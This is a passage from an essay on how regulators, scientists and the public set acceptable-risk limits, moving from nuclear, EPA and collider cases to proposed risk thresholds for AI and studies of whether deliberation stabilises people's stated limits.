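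The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals address individual risk for people within one mile of a plant and risk to society for everyone within 50 miles. The commission consulted the public on the goals and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It uses the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety measures.

Whether the aviation limit is stricter than Britain's lower nuclear limit depends on the unit, even though the aviation figure is 1,000 times smaller. Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year. One in a billion per flight-hour is then 1 in 333,000 per aircraft-year, which is laxer than one in a million per plant-year. For a passenger who flies 20 hours a year, the same limit is 1 in 50 million per year. For a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft, it is a 3% chance of at least one such failure each year. The harms also differ, since the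 failure of a full airliner can kill hundreds of people, while the British figure concerns one person's death.

The number in a risk limit can also change much more than the total risk it allows. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The stated limit more than tripled, although the total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

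Some limits differ even when they use the same units. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British limits on transporting dangerous substances set the acceptable annual chance at 1 in a million, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in 100 billion. The activities have different benefits, and a transport network may cover far more activity than one tunnel, but these differences seem unlikely to explain all of a 100,000-fold gap.

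Limits on the risk to a single person vary much less, and many regulators use one in a million a year. FDA also uses one in a million, but over a lifetime, which makes its limit about 70 times as strict. Koessler and colleagues found that a few regulators had looked at the risks people already run, much as Starr did, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

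### No fixed level at the Environmental Protection Agency

In 1987 a federal court ruled that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set limits on hazardous air pollutants in two steps. EPA first had to decide what risk was acceptable, considering only health. It then had to set a standard with an "ample margin of safety", and could also consider cost at this step. To prepare for the first step, EPA (1988) surveyed the risks that Americans already faced and the limits that official bodies had set. The individual risks ranged from 1 in 10 to less than 1 in 10 million. Exposure limits recommended by a national radiation council corresponded to a risk of 3 in 1,000. The Food and Drug Administration permitted industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish at a risk of 7 in 100,000, but limited the risk from additives in animal feed to 1 in a million.

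EPA concluded from this survey that no fixed level of risk was acceptable in all cases. It cited differences in benefits and alternatives, and also in how the risk figures were produced. Statisticians can count deaths on the road, but they have to estimate deaths from a pollutant using models and assumptions, so two identical figures may not be equally reliable. EPA also warned that the size of a risk depends on how one defines the activity. For example, the risk from a single leaking pipe may be trivial even when the combined risk from all the plants in the industry is not.

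Fischhoff welcomed the finding because he thought it would have been a serious indictment of American regulation if agencies had made the same demands of very different technologies.

But EPA also had to choose how to measure risk, and an activity's benefits do not determine which measure to use. One of its proposals was to allow each type of source to cause at most one cancer case a year. Another was to allow nobody a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000. Suppose one industry exposes 10 million people to a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, and another exposes 100 people to a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000. The first causes about 1.4 cancers a year and the second about one every 700 years. Both proposals protect public health in a recognisable sense, but the limit on cases would permit only the second industry, and the limit on individual risk would permit only the first.

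Under EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the agency would presume a risk acceptable if someone who breathed the highest concentration for 70 years had at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer as a result. It would then try to reduce the risk to below 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account. EPA stressed that 1 in 10,000 was not a rigid limit. It might accept a higher risk if the evidence was weak, or reject a lower one if very many people were exposed.

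### Scientists' own limits for a global catastrophe

Physicists who had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the Earth had no existing risk limits to copy, unlike regulators of factories and reactors.

In 1999 some members of the public worried about a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Their main fear was that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think such a disaster impossible, and both used evidence from space to calculate upper bounds on the risk. For instance, cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

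Kent (2003) objected to the risk levels that reviewers had called safe in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Wit Busza's group had at first written that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life left "a comfortable margin of error". Arnon Dar's group called its own bound of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied Dar's bound by the world population of 6 billion and got an expected 120 deaths. He thought that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone was at least as bad. The head of a review panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

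Kent then compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which called for efforts to reduce the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. He estimated that such events would typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is roughly a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is a billion times lower, or 1 in 10^15 a year. Counting the people who might live in the next billion years lowers the limit by another factor of 10 million.

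| Whose figure | Chance of catastrophe | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, "comfortable" | About 1 in 10,000 | Ten years |
| Arthur Compton, as the most he would accept | 3 in 1 million | The first atomic bomb tests |
| Dar's group, "safe" | 1 in 50 million | Ten years |
| "Asteroid test" | About 1 in 1 billion | One year |
| Kent, from the rules on radioactive waste | Well below 1 in 10^15 | One year |
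| Kent, including future people | Well below 1 in 10^22 | One year |

Compton, a leading physicist on the atomic bomb project, reportedly gave his figure to the writer Pearl Buck, who published it in 1959. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Several people involved in collider policy discussed the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent rejected this test, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one.

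The physicists' figures partly reflect how they argued. Busza's group was commenting on an upper bound, and the true risk may well have been zero. After Kent's criticism, the group removed its reassuring remarks, declined to say what bound would be acceptable, and rested its case on theory. Kent objected that the acceptable chance of destroying the world depended on the "personal risk criteria" of whichever scientists the laboratory had consulted, and that these might not match the views of the public or of risk specialists. He wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

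Kent's own limit also depends on where he started. Scaling up the British transport limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people would have given him about 1 in 6 trillion a year, and the Swiss limit would have given him 1 in 600 quadrillion. Dutch nuclear regulators require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely, and extending their rule to the whole of humanity would give a limit even lower than the last one in the table. He conceded that a full analysis should count the benefits of the research, which might justify a higher risk. His argument about 120 deaths is stronger because it doesn't depend on a borrowed limit.

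### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds for AI, meaning limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, releasing a model might be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by no more than a given number of percentage points. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safety measures once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a developer that looks only at capabilities cannot tell whether its safety measures keep the risk acceptable.

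Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a risk threshold, tracing the paths by which a model could cause harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. A developer gains from releasing a model and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, so its incentives are worse than a regulator's. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable once it has seen the estimate. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates,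 or that companies use outside assessors and have each one judge a single step, such as acquiring or releasing a weapon.

To choose the numbers, whoever sets the thresholds still has to decide how to weigh scientific advances against deaths, how much the cost of safety should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. They also have to choose the period the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit companies' annual planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

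The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, who responded to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, did not agree on how to choose thresholds either. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should disclose when a system exceeds one. They also agreed that whoever sets a threshold should justify it, but not on whether the justification should rest on people's preferences, expert opinion, limits from other industries, cost-benefit analysis or something else. They were reluctant to let governments act alone, which is compatible with Koessler and colleagues' view, since a regulator could make the final decision after consulting others. The survey may overstate support for thresholds, because participants were never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and some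 raised doubts anyway.

### What developers have committed to

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against risks from the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate one. If developers have acceptable-risk levels, they would most naturally state them in these frameworks.

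As of December 2025, none of the 12 frameworks in the evaluation did so. Three companies, OpenAI, xAI and Magic, put at least rough numbers on the harm they wanted to prevent, but not on the probability they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse of its models, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that promises to prevent such harm could accept a one-in-a-million chance of it or a one-in-ten chance. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds for misaligned AI were exploratory, and so did not attach risk acceptance criteria to them.

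Almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10%, for drawing on research and information shared within the industry. The scores cover what companies wrote down, so a company may have consulted people without mentioning it, but outsiders can't hold a developer to a limit it has not published.

### What writing a limit down changes

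Institutions seem to construct risk limits much as survey respondents do. The FDA relaxed its limit a hundredfold within four years, for reasons that would also have supported several other numbers, and regulators elsewhere started from whatever figures were available.

Once a limit exists, though, the way a risk is described has less room to affect decisions. If the forensic clinicians who read "20%" or "20 out of 100" had worked under a written rule against discharging anyone with more than a 30% chance of violence, both descriptions would have led to the same decision. The rule would not have protected the people who chose the 30% from the effects of wording, and it would not have made the clinicians' own estimates more stable, which also varied with the answer scale. EPA warned in 1989 that it could set its goals as exact numbers but could not estimate risks with the same confidence.

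Publishing a limit also lets other people examine the reasons for changing it, whereas a survey respondent can change an answer from 1% to 0.1% within a week without explaining why. Kent could expose the flaws in the collider reviews because the physicists had put their judgments in writing. EPA asked for comments on its proposals before choosing between them, and opponents could challenge the final rules in court. FDA eventually had to give up its definition of "no residue", and explained in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* that the Justice Department had found the definition legally unsupportable.

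A limit can last without being a good one, since agencies can keep copying a poor number for decades. Some evidence suggests that a limit of one in a million matches what people want. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2024) argues that judgments elicited by the researchers Finkel and Johnson support treating risks below that level as negligible. But "one in a million" is also a common expression, and officials have used it as a limit since the 1970s. People may have arrived at the regulators' figure because they share the regulators' values, or because it is the small number they know best.

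AI developers' risk limits have so far had little of this stability. Their published frameworks don't give a probability that anyone could compare with a risk estimate, and many use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several developers judge their risks relative to those of competitors, so one company's lower standards can give another a reason to lower its own. Some have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Unless companies record what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something about the risk or has decided to accept more of it.

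## Whether answers settle with information and deliberation

An institution can keep its risk limit stable by writing it down, and members of the public might reach a more stable answer by taking more time. If people construct their preferences, they can do it in half a minute on the phone, or over several days with briefings, opposing arguments and a chance to change their minds.

Answering carefully could make a person's answers to equivalent questions more consistent, make her answer last longer, or bring it closer to what she values. One improvement does not guarantee the others. Someone who writes "1%" on a card and reads it to every pollster will give the same answer for years, but that doesn't show that 1% reflects her values.

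### Building a value step by step

In the early 1990s American economists were surveying people about what they would pay to protect lakes, forests and clean air, and a court ruling had given such surveys more weight in deciding what polluters should pay. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people value these things strongly but not in dollars. They cited a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, yet the multiples were almost identical. A death caused by alcohol averaged 0.91 times the $1 million standard and 0.89 times the $10,000 standard. Taken literally, one group valued the loss at $910,000 and the other at $8,900. The groups agreed on how the losses ranked but not on their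 dollar values, as people also do with punitive damages.

Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should work like architects, helping people build a defensible value, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. They illustrated their method with a pollutant spilled into Lake Michigan. Analysts begin by listing everything about the spill that matters to people. Dead fish, for example, can mean ugly beaches, lost jobs and lost genetic diversity. Scientists supply the facts, and three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen for their different outlooks, supply the values.

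Members of each group then score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 and say how much each scale matters compared with the others. The analysts check that these weights are consistent. Someone who says that scale A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should also say that A matters eight times as much as C. The analysts add up the weighted scores and convert the total to dollars, using an item whose price they know, such as a ton of commercially caught fish. Finally, they vary the scores and weights to see which ones change the result, and discuss those again with the groups.

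This method involves fewer than 100 people, compared with the hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey, but it examines their values in more depth. Participants can say how much ugly beaches matter without understanding lake chemistry. The analysts also record what participants took into account, so critics can see it. Gregory and colleagues accepted that their method would affect people's values, as every method does, and that they could not know exactly how.

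In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for reducing faults in how people construct preferences. People may, for example, solve the wrong problem by using objectives they would not consider the most important if they thought about it. The code depends on the purpose of the measurement, such as predicting what people will do or designing a policy. A pollster predicting a referendum on AI should probably question people who are as hurried and poorly informed as the voters will be, while a regulator setting a limit has reason to help people think first.

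### How a panel could arrive at a limit for AI

A panel on AI could follow the same steps. Its members would list what they hope to gain and fear losing, including who would benefit and who would control the systems. Specialists would tell them how long a safer system might take to develop. The organisers would specify the harm, the period and what happens if governments refuse.

Suppose the harm is the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and refusing means getting the same benefits safely ten years later. One member compares each outcome with a future in which AI goes well. She judges the catastrophe to be 100 times as bad as never getting the benefits, and never getting them to be ten times as bad as getting them ten years late. The catastrophe should then be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, and the formula for *p\** gives her a limit of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

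The organisers then ask for the same judgment in two other ways. When they ask her to compare the catastrophe with the delay directly, she says the catastrophe is 200 times as bad, which implies a limit of 0.5%. When they ask for the highest chance of catastrophe she would accept, she says 1%. They then show her all three limits in several units.

| Limit | As odds | Average deaths, if the catastrophe kills 800 million | Chance of catastrophe if ten companies each take the same risk |
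|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 8 million | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 4 million | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | 1.0% |

She may decide that an average of 8 million deaths is too many to accept for saving ten years, and settle on 0.1%. She may realise that by "100 times as bad" she only meant "much worse". Or she may remember that her mother has dementia and cannot wait ten years for a cure. If the delay then seems as bad to her as never getting the benefits, her own weights give a limit of 1%. Average deaths draw attention to the harm, so the organisers should also show how many people would die waiting for the benefits.

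A randomised survey shows each respondent one version of a question, to measure how much answers differ between versions. On a panel, every member sees all the versions, so she can reconcile her answers or explain why they differ. The organisers can then check which of her judgments affect the decision. If she thinks she would lose 20% of the benefits through delay instead of 10%, her limit on acceptable risk doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the decision stays the same if forecasters put the risk at 2%.

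Some people will not want to give ratios. In one survey about air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a payment or offered nothing, although their other answers showed they valued cleaner air highly. Gregory and colleagues hoped to reduce such refusals by asking what an improvement was worth instead of what people would pay for it, but they expected some people would still find it repugnant to put numbers on values. If someone believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, the organisers should record her limit as zero and not press her for a number.

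### Whether care makes answers consistent

*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a small trial of part of the building code. Two managers of oyster habitats practised making trade-offs, first with values that the researchers gave them and then on a familiar decision, before weighing up the problem they had come to solve. The practice was meant to avoid the prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose. This effect is the usual explanation for the conflicting answers about the two highway safety programmes. The managers' weights appeared to be free of it, but a trial with two people can show only that the procedure is workable.

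Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied what kind of practice helps preferences become stable. They needed a subject on which nobody had preferences yet, so they used unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the 84 students expected the points to determine most of their pay. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. The other two groups chose between pairs of noises and then heard the one they had picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because one noise in each pair earned more points and was no louder or longer. The other group faced trade-offs, such as more points for a louder noise.

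All four groups then compared every possible pair of ten new noises. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, preferences also became more stable when people made a choice and when they made choices repeatedly.

These results support giving people difficult trade-offs before asking them for a limit. But every student in that study who faced difficult trade-offs also heard the noises they chose. A panel on AI would have to choose without experiencing the outcome, since nobody can go through a catastrophe and then reconsider. Practice can also settle people on an arbitrary number, as in Ariely's later experiments, where anchors kept affecting prices despite experience.

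Discussion may help in a different way. In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The articles pushed opinion in opposite directions. The difference remained when people talked only with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked with people who had read the other one.

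Those articles offered different arguments, so readers had some reason to reach different conclusions. In 2004, Druckman used logically equivalent wordings, including those of the disease problem. Framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people saw both wordings or discussed the problem in a group whose members had read different ones. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording reduced the effects less.

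"Disappeared" may be too strong a word, because Druckman's groups were too small to rule out a gap of about ten percentage points, the size that remained in DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions. A panel that has seen two wordings may also still be influenced by a third. For example, people who have compared "a 1% chance of catastrophe" with "a 99% chance of avoiding one" may still change their answers when they see the risk per year.

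Presenting two sides is not enough either. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Druckman and Dennis Chong tested how adults and students responded to arguments about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of the arguments mattered more than how often people heard them, and competition between arguments changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. If the organisers of an AI panel paired a vivid account of human extinction with a dull one of economic growth, the panel would still lean towards the vivid one.

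Deliberative polls use discussion on a larger scale. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues compared participants' rankings of policy options before and after deliberation in several such polls. Afterwards, more people ranked the options as if they lay along one shared line, for instance from strictest to most lenient, particularly on issues that had received little public attention. This makes it easier to combine their answers into a group decision, because majorities are less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But this is evidence of consistency within a group, and each member might still give a different limit in percentages than in odds.

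### How far discussion moves people

People's answers can change greatly after deliberation. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls of their customers, and the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Willingness to pay is a judgment about a trade-off, as an acceptable-risk level is, whereas the evidence on AI is about how likely people think a catastrophe is.

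In March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

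The medians exaggerate the change. Of the 89 people, 61% chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the bands were 20 points wide, the median could jump a long way when fairly few people moved to the next band.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it. Before the event, estimates did not clearly differ by familiarity, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher ones. Newcomers may have constructed an estimate from what they had just heard, or they may have had more to learn. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some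 may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

To separate learning from the influence of the speaker, organisers could randomly assign half of an audience to hear a pessimist first and an optimist second, and reverse the order for the other half. If both halves ended with similar estimates, they would probably be responding to the arguments. If the estimates depended on who spoke first, they would be unstable even after a balanced debate. At Harvard, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, but this does not show that they learned, because a reassuring talk might also have raised their confidence.

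The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 specialists who were concerned about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

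| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments from the project, so discussion may explain little of even this slight convergence. Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than a random panel.

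The two groups nearly agreed about the risk of severe harm over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing. They disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450. Whether they agree on policy could therefore depend on the period a risk limit covers. If society accepted at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics would think AI safe enough and the concerned group would not. If the 1% limit applied to severe harm over a thousand years, both groups would think AI too dangerous.

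Neither project asked people what risk they would accept, and someone at Harvard could have raised her estimate from 50% to 70% without changing how much risk she would accept. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, which is one clue to their tolerance, but people can worry about a risk and still accept it.

### Whether considered answers last

There is less evidence on whether considered answers last. Hoeffler and Ariely's first study measured students' preferences in the same session they acquired them. The Harvard audience answered again straight after the event, and nobody has reported what they thought a month later. The forecasters' estimates barely moved over eight weeks, but they had firm views when they began.

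The effects of a single presentation often fade. Druckman and Nelson questioned people again ten days after they had read the articles on campaign finance and no longer found a difference between the two groups. Simon and colleagues' students largely returned to their earlier ratings of jobs within a week. This suggests that people's underlying attitudes are fairly stable, but a poll taken straight after a news story may record an opinion that will be gone in two weeks.

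A regulator needs a limit that will hold for years. The organisers of a panel could bring the members back after six months and ask for their limits again without showing them their earlier answers. A comparison group that had only filled in a short survey would show whether deliberation made the limits more stable. The organisers should also ask why any limits had changed, since in six months the members may have learned that a safer system will be available sooner than they thought.

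### Whether the answer is closer to what a person values

It is hard to tell whether careful questioning brings people closer to their own values, because there is no correct answer to check against. Gregory and colleagues therefore judged methods by their procedure, for example by whether they cover everything people care about, separate facts from values and leave out irrelevant considerations.

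Researchers can test whether a method covers everything people care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly had listed an average of 7.4 objectives but ticked 13.6, and they had not listed more than half of those they ticked. When they ranked the objectives, 71% had failed to list at least one of their top five, and 10% had failed to list the most important one.

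Some students may have ticked items because they sounded sensible, and the rankings may also be constructed. But people are unlikely to put something in their top five just because it was on a list. If students forget what mattered to them in a choice they have already made, people who answer a question about AI in half a minute must forget a great deal. They might think of extinction and cures for disease but not of who would control the technology. A limit that takes more of a person's objectives into account has a better claim to represent her values, even if it varies with the wording as much as her first answer did.

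Who writes the list of options also matters. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public. The organisers supplied 92 statements, and participants contributed another 44, not counting duplicates and unsuitable entries that the organisers removed. Participants wrote all five of the most popular statements. The top one was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they do not understand. Concerns about good governance generally ranked above any specific risk.

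Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise ranked priorities without deliberating as a panel, and nobody asked them how much risk they would accept. But the same approach could provide a panel's starting list of objectives, if the organisers used different rules for what to leave out. The project removed statements that nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That was reasonable for helping OpenAI decide what to test, but on a panel setting an acceptable-risk level, the same rule would exclude some of the people whose limit is zero.

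## Whether instability removes the authority of lay answers

A citizen who has heard both sides may still name one limit in percentages and another in odds. A sceptic could use this to argue, in four steps, that nobody should treat the public's limits as authoritative:

1. A stated acceptable-risk level has authority because it reports a value that the person holds.
2. Equivalent questions produce different levels.
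3. So no one level is the value that the person holds.
4. So none of the levels has authority.

If the argument is sound, regulators cannot use the Australian survey, or even a better one, to learn how much AI risk is too much.

### The sceptics' case

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied similar reasoning to democracy as a whole in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003) and in a chapter called "Democracy with Attitudes". He accepted that citizens have real values and beliefs, but thought these too incomplete and inconsistent to give governments definite preferences to follow. In American surveys from 1984 to 1986, 20–25% of people said the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor", although both phrases describe the same programmes.

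Wording can affect real votes too. In 1997 Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes. Polls suggested that residents would vote to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment", as Californians had done the year before. The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, which would have had the same legal effect, and 55% voted no.

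Bartels argues that democratic theorists have no account of why one of these wordings would be more appropriate than the other. They cannot pick the one that best reflects citizens' preferences, because the preferences citizens express depend on the wording. He also doubts that a few days of deliberation would help, although Druckman's experiments, published a year later, suggest that hearing both wordings often does. As a fallback, Bartels considers what the political scientist William Riker called an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", in which voters sometimes block their leaders but cannot direct them. That is weak protection against an AI catastrophe, because voters might not survive to punish the government for its decision.

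The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler (2003) make a related point in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* about anyone who decides how options are presented. Suppose cafeteria customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director can't arrange the food according to what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should put first whatever is best for the customers and leave them free to take something else.

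A survey designer must choose whether to ask for percentages or odds, and whether to mention the benefit or the danger first. If people have no preference before they are asked, no neutral wording could reveal one.

Sunstein and Thaler seem right about neutrality, but their remedy works badly for limits on catastrophic risk. To steer people towards the limit that is best for them, the designer would have to know already how much danger is worth accepting, which is what she was trying to find out. Sunstein and Thaler accept that evidence alone will not settle disputes about values. Their approach also depends on letting people opt out, which is impossible in a global catastrophe.

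Thaler and Sunstein dismiss arranging a cafeteria's food at random, but randomising the wording of survey questions is more useful because it shows how much the wording affects the answers. Someone still has to choose which wordings to include, but critics can propose others and repeat the survey.

### Whether different answers mean there is no value

The second step of the sceptical argument requires the questions to be equivalent, and in some of Bartels's examples they aren't. In 1950, 36% of Americans said they would let communist newspaper reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. The earlier question had reminded them of fairness, and Bartels suspects that most observers would find the 73% more legitimate.

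He replies that no questionnaire can raise every relevant consideration, so we can't say when to stop adding them. But this makes the answers incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being arbitrary. Druckman (2001) traces much of the charge of citizen incompetence to two conjectures: that framing effects show people relying on arbitrary information, and that elites often use framing to manipulate them. The reporters example does not support the first conjecture, because it is sensible to consider whether a rule treats both sides alike.

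For acceptable levels of AI risk, the evidence for the second step is indirect and mixed. Two ways of measuring tolerated risk agreed on average in the study of blocked arteries, but the forensic clinicians' decisions depended heavily on the number format. Stated limits on AI risk probably vary with wording, but nobody knows by how much.

Constructing an answer when asked does not by itself make the answer suspect. The law professor Claire Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that people often have good reason not to keep a complete ranking of everything they might want. She does think it fair to call people irrational if they like a treatment that cures 80% of patients but dislike one that fails to cure 20%. On her view, people who had never thought about AI risk before the interviewer called did nothing wrong by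 working out a limit on the spot. The sceptic has to show that an equivalent question would have led them to a different limit.

Even then, the third step does not follow, because one of a person's answers may still match the limit she really holds. The sceptic could make the weaker claim that we can't tell which answer is right. That is often true, but researchers can sometimes discard a wording because they can show that people misread it.

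The third step also treats everyone alike. Some people would answer the same way under every wording, for example because they refuse all such gambles on principle. Others may hold a value that is real but vague. A woman might be sure only that a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high. She has no single acceptable level of risk, but her view still rules out many levels.

### Standing to decide

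A vote counts as much as any other even if the voter decides in the polling booth, because voters' authority comes from their right to take part in the decision. This is a counterexample to the assumption in the first step that an answer has authority only if it reports something already in the person's mind.

In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), the economist Robert Sugden defends a similar view of what people buy. In experiments he cites, people who faced the same choice twice within a few minutes chose differently about a quarter of the time. He imagines going into a shop on a hot day and buying a can of sweet drink, which he normally dislikes. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would not have bought one. He knows that his preference is unstable, but he values being able to act on it, even on reflection. In *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*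 (2008), he disputes the claim that inconsistent preferences make some form of paternalism inevitable.

Sugden applies this argument to an experiment on unpleasant noises. People whose social security numbers began with high digits asked for 60% more money to listen to the noise than people with low ones, although a later replication found a smaller effect. Sugden imagines two typical participants, Alan, who asks for $3.55, and Betty, who asks for $5.76. He sees nothing irrational in either price, because no single price for listening to the noise is the rational one.

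Alan and Betty can each have their own price, but they have to live with the same AI systems, even if Alan's limit on AI risk is one in a thousand and Betty's is one in a million. A rule that follows Alan's limit exposes Betty to a risk she refuses, and a rule that follows hers denies him benefits he wants. Sugden's case for respecting unstable preferences is strongest where the chooser bears the consequences. He also accepts that people may sometimes want to restrict their own choices, for example by supporting laws against making serious decisions while drunk. They might likewise want a rule against settling catastrophic risks by a quick poll.

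In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, the political scientist Lisa Disch (2011) offers a defence that applies to shared decisions. Disch thinks political representation helps people form their preferences. She therefore faults the expectation that governments will follow existing preferences, which leaves some researchers dismayed to find that preferences depend on context. She judges the legitimacy of representation by what she calls reflexivity, roughly how far a political system encourages people to object to what others say and do on their behalf.

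In *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Disch gives the example of leaded petrol. Americans in the 1970s had not been asking for unleaded petrol, but political leaders raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for it. On this view, if a politician campaigned for a limit of one in a million on catastrophic AI risk and won, the limit could have democratic authority even if none of her voters had thought of that number before.

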